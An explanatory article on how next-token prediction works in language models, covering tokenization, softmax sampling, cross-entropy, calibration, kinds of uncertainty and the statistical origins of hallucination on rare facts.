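# How next-token prediction and training data shape uncertainty in language model outputs

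## How a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every piece of text that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model in the same narrow sense, as a model that predicts the next word from the words before it. The model produces translations, answers and computer code by repeating that prediction many times. Each prediction yields a set of probabilities, so a further step has to pick the word. That step usually involves chance, which is why the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions.

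### Tokens and the vocabulary

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. Most common English words are single tokens, often including the space before them. Rarer words and many words in other languages are split into several tokens. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, including three for "Trägheit" (inertia).

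Developers usually build the vocabulary with an algorithm called byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the most frequent adjacent pair in a large body of text, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new entry, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) gives the example of the string abcababc. The most frequent pair is ab, and replacing it with d gives dcddc. The most frequent pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The string has shrunk from eight symbols to three, while the vocabulary has grown from three entries to five. The single characters stay in the vocabulary, so a model can handle a string that wasn't in its training data by spelling it out (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, *Language Models*, 2023).

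A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026). Some current models have far larger vocabularies, such as the Chinese model Qwen3.5, which has about 248,320 tokens according to an online tutorial, *Chapter 2 · Tokenization*.

### From scores to probabilities

Given a text, the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are logits. They can be any real numbers, positive or negative, so they are not yet probabilities. A formula called the softmax converts them. If the vocabulary has k tokens with logits u₁ to uₖ, the probability of token i is

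pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / (exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₖ))

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results sum to 1. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the calculation with the prompt "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary cut down to four words. The exponentials in the table add up to about 7.5, and each word's probability is its exponential divided by that total.

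| Next token | Logit | Exponential of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.44 |
| the | 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.33 |
| your | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

The last column is a next-token distribution. With a real vocabulary, it would have tens of thousands of rows, nearly all close to zero. None would be exactly zero, because an exponential is always positive, so even an absurd continuation has a small probability.

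### Drawing one token at a time

To continue the prompt, the software draws a token according to these probabilities. It can do this by generating a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 gives "all", one from 0.44 to 0.77 gives "the", one from 0.77 to 0.92 gives "your", and anything higher gives "that". If the number is 0.31, the software appends "all" to the text and runs the network again on "So long and thanks for all".

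The new distribution is quite different. In the textbook's example, "the" now has probability 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. The software draws one of these tokens, appends it, and repeats the process until it draws a special token that marks the end of the response. The network processes the model's earlier output in the same way as the user's words, so a strange draw early on becomes part of the context for everything after it.

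The software can avoid randomness by always taking the most probable token, a method called greedy decoding. An identical prompt then gives identical text, at least in principle. Jurafsky and Martin report that developers seldom run large models this way, because the text is generic and repetitive. If the software instead samples from the full distribution, it picks odd tokens often enough to spoil sentences, because there are so many of them, even though each one is very unlikely. Most systems reduce this problem while keeping some randomness, by making the likely tokens even more likely (temperature) or excluding the least likely ones (truncation) before sampling.

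The dominant language models today generate text one token at a time, but a few systems work differently. Baptista and colleagues describe diffusion language models, which start from a noisy block of text and refine the whole block step by step.

### The probability of a whole text

The chance that the loop writes "all" and then "the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works at any length. This is the chain rule of probability: the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

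P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". When there is a prompt, every factor is also conditional on the prompt.

The product of the token probabilities shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If each token of a 100-token answer has probability 0.9, the exact answer has probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, roughly 1 in 38,000. A model can therefore assign a high probability to one token at every step and still almost never produce the same paragraph twice. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, describe generation as a walk down a tree, where each token is a choice of branch. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token paths, but a tiny fraction of them have nearly all the probability.

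### Where two runs part

Most of the branching between runs is harmless because it changes only the wording of the answer, but sometimes a difference in a single token leads to a different answer.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to name the current British head of state and begins by writing the current year. If it samples 2021, it goes on to answer Queen Elizabeth, and if it samples 2024, it answers King Charles. Hardly any uncertainty remains when the model reaches the name, because the year has already determined the answer. Bigelow and colleagues call a token like the year a forking token.

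To find tokens that change the final answer, researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, write an answer by greedy decoding. At each position in that answer, they substituted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5% and had the model complete the text 30 times from each one. In one physics question, the answer depended on one digit. The model gave a probability of 54% to "9", which begins the wrong answer, 9.8, and 29% to "8", which begins the right answer, 8.9. In another question, the reasoning had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. At the 34th token the model wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, who was born on that day in 1967. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, had been the most likely outcome before that token, but almost disappeared from the completions after it. Estimating the model's confidence at the first token of this response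 gives about 40%, while estimating it at the last token gives about 100%.

How often this happens depends heavily on the task. Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical test to detect abrupt shifts in the likely final answer. They found at least one shift in 43% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and in 27% of those from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. They found shifts in 63% of puzzles about joining the last letters of names, and in none of the simple coin-tracking puzzles. The method uses around a million tokens per response, so they tested only about 30 questions per task. The percentages are rough and come from one old model, but the mechanism applies to any system that generates text by building on its own earlier random choices.

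The fork can come at a token that looks unimportant, such as the opening bracket in one of the maths problems. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) contains a similar case from a small Llama model made by Meta. The model's solution to a problem about a birthday party began "There are 4 friends". The most probable next token was a comma, and the solution that followed left out the host. When the next token was "invited" instead, the solution included the host and was correct. This second solution came from a version of the model modified to favour very common tokens less. But the unmodified model already ranked "invited" second or third, so ordinary sampling could also produce the correct solution.

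### Pretraining and post-training

The probabilities come from the network's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce a penalty for poor predictions. Llama 3.1 405B was pretrained on over 15 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Jurafsky and Martin cite an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and responded with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That response would have been reasonable as a continuation of a list of exercises.

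Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers first train the model to imitate chosen answers to instructions, then to favour responses that people or other models rate higher, and then, by reinforcement learning, to reach correct results on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Post-training changes the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, but the model still produces text by repeatedly drawing a token and appending it.

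### Measuring uncertainty: entropy and calibration

Some next-token distributions are nearly certain and others wide open, and it helps to have a number for the difference. The usual one is entropy, from the information theory that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits because its tosses are easier to predict, and a coin with heads on both sides has zero because it always lands heads.

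The same formula applies to tokens. The four-word distribution after "So long and thanks for" has an entropy of 1.75 bits, close to the 2 bits it would have if all four words were equally likely. After "all" is added, the entropy of the next step drops to 1.02 bits. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the average entropies of its steps, which follows from taking logarithms in the chain rule.

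Entropy at one position can be a poor guide to uncertainty about the whole answer. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model choosing between "company" and "company's", where entropy may be high even though both choices lead to the same answer. The only sure way to find out whether a token affects the answer is to change it and let the model finish, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

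A model can also have low entropy and be wrong. The 90/10 coin has low entropy whichever side is more likely to land up. Calibration describes whether the probabilities can be trusted. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announces a 70% chance of rain, and her other percentages hold up in the same way. If it rains on only half of those days, she is overconfident. One day's weather cannot show whether she is well calibrated, because calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together.

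A calibrated forecaster can still be of little use. In a town where it rains on 60 days out of 200, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a second forecaster says 90% on 50 of the days, 45 of which are wet, and 10% on the other 150, 15 of which are wet. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts are far more helpful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Each of his forecasts has an entropy of 0.47 bits, compared with 0.88 bits for the first forecaster's. A language model is calibrated in the same sense if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

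Three questions remain. Why can a model produce different outputs when each point in its training text had only one next token? How does the training data affect whether a model is confident or unsure, especially on subjects the data rarely or never covered? How does this variation in outputs affect test results, when the scored answers might have been different on another run?

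## Why training on the next token teaches a spread of continuations

At each position in the training text, a language model produces a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The training algorithm penalises it more when it gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Over many positions, the lowest penalty goes to a model whose probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Popular explanations often describe this as training the model to output the most likely next token, but picking that token is an optional step that happens later, when the software generates text.

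### The loss and its minimum

The penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which at each position is −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The loss is 0.69 nats when q is 0.5, 2.30 when q is 0.1, and 4.61 when q is 0.01.

Suppose a prefix appears 100 times in the training data. Token A follows it 60 times, B 30 times and C 10 times. The table gives the average loss for three predictions a model could make.

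| Prediction for A, B and C | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.85 |

The confident prediction, which gives A a probability of 0.98, has almost no loss on the 60 occasions when A follows, but a loss of 4.61 nats on each of the other 40. Its average loss is higher than that of treating all three tokens as equally likely, and about twice that of a model that predicts 0.6 for A. Yet both models rank A first, so under greedy decoding both would write A every time and have the same accuracy, 60%.

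Training moves q, the model's probability for A, towards 0.6 by adjusting the logits. Each time A follows the prefix, the algorithm raises A's logit in proportion to 1 − q. Each time another token follows, it lowers A's logit in proportion to q. At q = 0.98, the 60 occurrences of A raise the logit in proportion to 60 × 0.02 = 1.2, and the other 40 lower it in proportion to 40 × 0.98 = 39.2. The increases and decreases balance when 60(1 − q) = 40q, which gives q = 0.6.

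The general result follows from splitting the average loss into two parts. Write p for the frequencies in the data and q for the model's probabilities. Then

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p log(p/q) over all tokens. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies. In the example, the entropy is 0.90 nats, and the confident prediction adds a divergence of about 0.96. Training can remove only the divergence, because the entropy does not depend on the model. Researchers call the entropy the irreducible loss.

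The model's probabilities are only as good a guide to the world as its training data. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) states that minimising cross-entropy gives well-calibrated confidence when the training data represent the task.

In a real corpus, most long prefixes occur only once, followed by a single token. A model that memorised every passage could reach a training loss near zero by giving that token a probability near 1. Models usually can't do this because they have no separate entry for each prefix. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 37 tokens per parameter, and all of those tokens share the same parameters. Adjusting the parameters to fit one passage also changes the predictions for similar passages, so the model learns something close to the frequencies of next tokens across contexts it treats alike. Models do memorise some passages, mainly those repeated many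 times in the data, and for these they put nearly all the probability on the memorised continuation.

### Three causes of the same spread

A distribution of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can have different causes, and one is that several continuations are valid. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a text that begins "Vänern is". Vänern is a Swedish lake, and a writer could next describe its size, its location or its fish, so even a perfect model would spread its probability over many tokens.

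Continuations also vary because the context omits who is writing or why. After "The most popular sport here is", an English writer might continue with "football", an Indian writer with "cricket" and a Canadian with "hockey". Each writer is certain, but the prefix doesn't identify the country, so the best prediction follows the mix of writers in the data. An earlier mention of Mumbai would remove most of the spread, so the loss of 0.90 nats is irreducible only for a fixed amount of context.

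*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests predictions made with missing information. The researchers programmed simulated worlds in which a fixed rule determines an outcome, such as whether a journal accepts a paper, from a set of underlying facts. They then wrote memos that reveal only some of those facts. For one memo about a theoretical paper with sound arguments and a narrow topic, the exact probability of acceptance is 0.860. The full set of facts would determine the outcome, but no one who has only the memo could justify a more confident forecast. The lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve rose as the researchers withheld more facts.

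A model may also spread its probability because it lacks knowledge. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one obvious continuation, "Sweden". A model that divides its probability between Sweden, Finland and Norway hasn't learned this fact, perhaps because it is rare in the training data. More data or a larger network could remove this spread.

The probabilities alone do not show whether a spread comes from variation in the data or from something the model has not learned. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to answers A, B and C. If the answers occur in those proportions, the model cannot lower its expected loss any further. If only A is correct, it could still lower its loss by 0.51 nats, and if only C is correct, by 2.30 nats.

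### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the thing the model has to predict, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has failed to learn. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a fair coin, for which no extra training data would allow a better forecast than 50% heads.

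Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty correspond to the two parts of the loss. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution over answers and epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between that distribution and the model's. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) applies the same definitions to a single token. Under these definitions, a model that gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.98 has very low output entropy but high epistemic uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one, not how unsure the model appears.

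Uncertainty from missing context is hard to classify as aleatoric or epistemic. It is aleatoric for a fixed prompt, since more training would not reduce it, but a single follow-up question can remove it. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use three categories because each calls for a different response. A system that lacks knowledge should abstain or look the answer up, and a system given an unclear question should ask what the user meant. When several answers are valid, the system can give one of them. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also calls the division into aleatoric and epistemic too crude for language models.

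### Attempts to tell the causes apart

Nobody knows the true distribution for ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in. They ran two of Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 billion and 65 billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended. They then selected tokens on which the small model had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits. They classed the small model's uncertainty about a token as epistemic if the large model was almost certain, and as aleatoric if the large model was about equally unsure.

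They then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the class from the small model's internal activations, without access to the large model. Given one token of each kind, it ranked them correctly 93% of the time. Ranking by the small model's entropy was correct only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The classifier was trained only on Wikipedia, but it still ranked 79% of pairs correctly on code. This suggests that the small model's activations contain information about the type of uncertainty that its output probabilities do not show. However, the task was easier than a practical one because the researchers had left out borderline tokens. Including them lowered classification accuracy from 85% to about 75%. The labels are also imperfect, because a fact that neither model has learned is labeled aleatoric.

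Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. They appended a candidate next token to the prompt, added a marker for the start of a new document, and repeated the prompt. They expected the model to copy the candidate if it lacked the relevant fact, and to be little affected by it if the prompt had many valid continuations. The method ranked pairs correctly about 70% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, but performed close to chance for Pythia, another family of open models.

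Other methods sample several answers and measure how much they differ. Tomov and colleagues put a 2024 method by Yadkori and colleagues in this group, and they explain why such methods had seemed to work so well. Most tests used questions with one correct answer. On those questions, a model that spreads its probability widely cannot give a high probability to the right answer, so high entropy implies high epistemic uncertainty. This is no longer true when several answers are correct. For any output distribution, the true distribution could match it exactly or put all its probability on the answer the model assigned the lowest probability, and no formula that uses only the output distribution can distinguish between these cases.

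To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated the correct distribution of answers to each question by counting how often facts occur together in text. For the name of one princess in *Frozen*, they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so a model should answer Elsa about two-thirds of the time. The existing methods fell to near-random performance on such questions. Averaging several models doesn't solve the problem either. If each model is certain of a different answer, their disagreement looks like ignorance, even though the average may be exactly right.

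The proof does not rule out methods that change the prompt and observe what happens. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that samples ten answers and attributes the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a knowledge gap or both. To check this, the researchers clarified the questions and sampled again. For questions that the method had labelled ambiguous, the uncertainty score of Llama 3 8B fell by 37%, from 1.87 to 1.18. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures ambiguity from the different ways of reading the question instead of from the answers, because answers also reflect what the model knows.

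Goloburda and colleagues tested the three causes separately. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single answer, one with several valid answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer. They applied 16 uncertainty measures to five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and scored each measure by how well it identified bad answers, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, scored 0.59 on single-answer questions and 0.43 on questions with several valid answers. The model's stated confidence scored 0.61 on the former and 0.26 on the latter.

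When a question has N equally good answers, each has a probability of only 1/N, so a well-informed model looks unsure. Vague questions caused the opposite error. The models usually settled on one reading and answered it consistently, so they looked sure when they should have asked for clarification. All five models had been through post-training, which may be why vague questions produced so little spread in their answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) supports this account by showing that uncertainty scores predict errors better when combined with a signal of whether the question is ambiguous.

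### Calibration on single tokens

If base models learn the frequencies in their data, their probabilities should be calibrated, at least on material similar to the training text. Multiple-choice questions are a convenient way to test this because the answer is a single token (A, B, C or D).

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested base and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. It sorted the probabilities each model gave the four answer options into ten bands and compared the average probability in each band with the share of options that were correct. The average gap ranged from 4 to 10 percentage points for the base models, with a mean of 6, and from 11 to 42 points for the post-trained versions in their normal chat format, with a mean of 22. The gap was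 larger after post-training even though all six models answered more questions correctly. Reward-based training doesn't train a model's probabilities to match frequencies, so it won't necessarily preserve calibration.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why a base model can be calibrated without reaching the minimum of the loss. A model that is right on only 60% of the yes-or-no questions it answers with 70% confidence could lower its loss by about 0.02 nats per question just by reducing its confidence on those questions to 60%. This simple correction requires no new facts, and pretraining should find most corrections of that kind. The argument is partly conjecture, because it assumes that training finds the improvements that the network can easily learn, but it fits the measurements. It also explains how a model can be calibrated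 even when it gets many answers wrong. The small base model Gemma 3 4B answered only 49% of the MMLU questions correctly, yet the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 6 points.

A model can be well calibrated even if it ignores its input, like the weather forecaster who says 30% every morning. Dai and colleagues can detect such a model in their simulated worlds by comparing each forecast with the exact probability of the outcome. Ordinary benchmarks record only one outcome per question, so researchers must average over groups of questions.

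The good results also depend on reading the probabilities directly. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the same base models to write their confidence in an answer as a percentage, the average gap grew to between 17 and 52 points. A model can have well-calibrated probabilities for answer letters and still write poor estimates of its own reliability, because nothing in pretraining links the two.

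On open-ended questions, the first token's probability also reflects the choice of wording ("Paris" or "It's Paris"), so whole answers need a different measure of calibration. Base-model token probabilities are still somewhat useful there. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored confidence in answers from the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B by the average token probability under its base model. The calibration gap fell from 17 points to 3 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. On Natural Questions, which is based on real search queries, it fell from 45 to 25, which is still far from calibrated.

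### Changing the pretraining objective

Since the spread comes from the loss function, a different loss should produce a different spread. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) starts by rewriting cross-entropy as a reward, as if the model drew a token and received a reward when it matched the training text. A reward of 1 for every match would favour a model that always picks A in the 60/30/10 example, as the popular explanation of pretraining implies. Cross-entropy corresponds to a reward of 1/q, where q is the model's probability for the correct token, so the reward is 2 when q is 0.5 and 10 when q is 0.1. The larger reward for unlikely tokens exactly makes up for the model drawing them less often, so rare continuations keep their share.

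Wu and colleagues then changed the reward to

(1/q)^((1 − q)^β)

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary cross-entropy. With β = −0.25, the reward for a token with probability 0.5 rises from 2 to 2.28, which favours precision by concentrating probability on the correct token. With β = 0.5, it falls to 1.63, which favours diversity by allowing a flatter distribution. With either nonzero β, the pushes in the 60/30/10 example no longer balance at the data's frequencies. At β = −0.25, they balance at about 0.61, 0.30 and 0.09. Another variant keeps β at 0 and adds a small penalty for drawing a wrong token from outside the 100 most probable.

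The models had 1 billion to 20 billion parameters, and each was pretrained on 500 billion tokens. The versions had similar final perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss, but clearly different entropy. At first this made little difference to benchmark scores. Across 19 benchmarks, the 1-billion-parameter models averaged 31.4 with the precise setting, 31.6 with ordinary cross-entropy and 31.1 with the diverse setting.

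Larger differences appeared after the researchers trained the bigger models further, finishing with reinforcement learning on mathematics. In the 4-billion and 10-billion-parameter models, the precise setting beat the diverse one on average accuracy, on majority votes and on the chance that at least one of 64 attempts was correct. A more diverse model might have been expected to benefit most, because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model produces. The diverse models lost most of their entropy early in reinforcement learning, and their solutions became much shorter. The penalty on improbable tokens also helped, especially in the 10-billion-parameter model.

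The benefit may come from removing bad options while keeping good ones. A flatter distribution gives more probability to mistakes as well as to alternative solutions, and a long calculation has many steps where a mistake can occur. If this explanation is right, the result would apply only to tasks with checkable answers. Wu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on mathematics, so we don't know whether a more precise distribution would also help with tasks such as fiction, where many continuations are good.

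## Why facts that are rare in the training data stay uncertain

Pretraining moves a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its data, but users also ask about things that the data rarely or never mention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call a plausible but false statement like these a hallucination.

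Kalai and Vempala (2024) began the statistical explanation for such errors in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They distinguished systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, which follow from rules that a model can learn, from arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from anything else in the data. One of their examples is a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor has to give sentences like this some probability, because people write them. But if a model generates one itself, it will almost certainly be false.

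### Estimating what the data leave out

How often a model invents such facts depends on how many of them are missing from its training data. There is a simple way to estimate this number from the data alone.

Suppose a small corpus mentions birthdays ten times. Four mentions are of Einstein's, three are of Marie Curie's, and three other people have one mention each. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next mention will be of someone new. It is the number of singletons, items that appear exactly once, divided by the total number of mentions, which here is 3 out of 10, or 30%.

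We can see why this works by picking one of the ten mentions at random and treating it as the last to arrive. It is new compared with the other nine only if it is a singleton, which happens three times in ten. Strictly, this is the chance of something new after nine mentions rather than ten, but the difference is negligible in a large corpus. The estimate is 30% rather than 60%, even though three of the five people are singletons, because it concerns mentions, not people.

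Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data, the fraction of items that appear exactly once (singletons) stays constant as the dataset grows. Developers also remove duplicate documents from training data, which turns some repeated facts into singletons. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear once, Kalai and Vempala expect a calibrated model to invent about half of the lunches it describes.

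### Testing whether a response is valid

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) derive this result from a more general one about classification. They compare generating text with the simpler task of judging whether a response is valid. A model that can't distinguish valid responses from errors will also generate errors.

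They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid texts and a set E of errors, and assume that the training data contain only valid ones. Half of the items in the validity test are valid texts, which appear as often as they do in real text. The other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It classifies a text as valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as an error otherwise. Theorem 1 then states that

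err ≥ 2 × errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the generative error rate, the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- errᵢᵢᵥ is the misclassification rate, the share of test items that the model classifies wrongly.
- |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ is the calibration gap. It compares how often the model generates texts from above the threshold with how often those same texts occur in real text.

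The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. When the model classifies an error as valid, it has given that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates that error at least twice as often as it appears in the test.

The other kind of misclassification is a valid text that the model classifies as an error. Suppose such texts make up 30% of real text, and so 15% of the test. If the calibration gap is zero, the model must also generate texts from below the threshold 30% of the time. But each valid text below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their total probability is at most |V|/|E|. Errors must therefore make up nearly all of the 30%, which is again twice the 15% of the test that was misclassified.

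A birthday that never appears in the training data gives a simple check of the theorem. One date is right and 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every date as an error. It gets half the test wrong, and the calibration gap is zero. The theorem's lower bound on the generative error rate is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The true rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

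This model is perfectly calibrated, with an entropy of 8.5 bits, and two samples from it agree about once in 365 tries. In this ideal case, a model that lacks a fact gives wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's three dates did.

The theorem is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a reason to expect this after pretraining. They show that δ is exactly the rate at which the training loss changes when one starts to scale up or down the probabilities of all texts above the threshold, relative to the rest. A large δ would therefore be another of the simple errors in confidence that pretraining tends to correct. A small δ is a weak condition, since even a model that gives every text the same probability has a δ of zero.

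### Birthdays, spelling and capitals

The theorem predicts different error rates for different subjects, depending on how hard the validity test is. Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the data, so a model can detect a misspelling in a sentence it was never trained on. Counting the letters in a word also follows a rule, but models often fail at it because they process tokens instead of letters, not because data is missing. Old trigram models, which predicted each word from the previous two, were also limited by their design. Whether a sentence begins "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only "out of" to predict the next word. It has no way to choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time, however much data it is trained on.

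Birthdays have no pattern to learn. Theorem 3 covers such facts in a simplified world where every prompt, such as a request for one person's birthday, has one correct answer chosen at random. The training text either gives the correct answer or abstains. After N training examples, with a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that are answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N.

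Kalai and colleagues give the example of a corpus in which 20% of birthday facts appear only once. A model pretrained on it should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Assuming no calibration gap, their formula gives a minimum error rate of 18.9% with a billion training examples, but only 7.7% with a million, because the allowance for chance is much larger. With 10,000 examples, the formula guarantees no minimum.

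The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, uses the fact that training can't depend on answers that are absent from the data. Those answers can therefore be treated as if they were drawn at random after training. Whatever the model does, it then performs no better than a coin toss on the validity test for people whose answers are missing. Theorem 1 translates this result into errors on the missing facts, and Good–Turing estimates how common those facts are.

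Singletons, the facts that appear only once in the training data, don't have to cause any errors. The supplement describes a calibrated model that memorises every birthday in the data, including the singletons, and chooses at random for everyone else, so it makes mistakes only about people whose birthdays aren't in the data. Its error rate is at most the singleton rate plus a small allowance for chance, which means the lower bound on errors can't be raised much.

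Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not necessarily stop a model from making up facts. Suppose 90% of texts responding to a question about someone's birthday give the date and 10% abstain, because people who write down a birthday usually know it. A calibrated model would give dates at the same 90% rate even for people whose birthdays it has not learned, so it would make up a date nine times out of ten.

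National capitals are arbitrary too, but texts mention nearly all of them many times. Their singleton rate is close to zero, and models rarely get them wrong. A low singleton rate removes one cause of error but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Most books and articles are listed on several websites, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

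### How far the theory holds

Some of the assumptions make the theorem's error estimate conservative. Real training text contains falsehoods, and users' questions differ from the training text, so models should make more errors than the theorem predicts. The assumption that answers are random and unrelated is more debatable, because real-world facts often provide clues about each other.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to a similar assumption in Kalai and Vempala's original version, that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Because false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model under this assumption would almost never say something both new and correct. In science, however, existing results make some untested ideas much more plausible than others. If each idea a model proposes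 has a 50% chance of being true, the model should produce one discovery for every hallucination, or one for every nine if the chance is 10%.

To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then compared the proposals with results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries in two families of open models. So a high singleton rate suggests that a model will make errors about birthdays, but in a field with some structure it can also mean that the model will propose more new ideas that turn out to be right.

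Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link with hallucination more directly in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 records of films with their actors, directors, genres and years. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records the models generated rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the theory allows a miscalibrated model to have an error rate below the singleton rate.

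The researchers then made models miscalibrated on purpose. They trained T5-small, a small neural language model, on invented biographies, 28% of which appeared only once. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. In two GPT-2 models, repetition reduced hallucinations only when it came at the start of training, and the reduction was 8–10%. These are small models trained on artificial facts, so the percentages may not carry over to large ones. The results do support the prediction that a model can make fewer errors by being less well calibrated.

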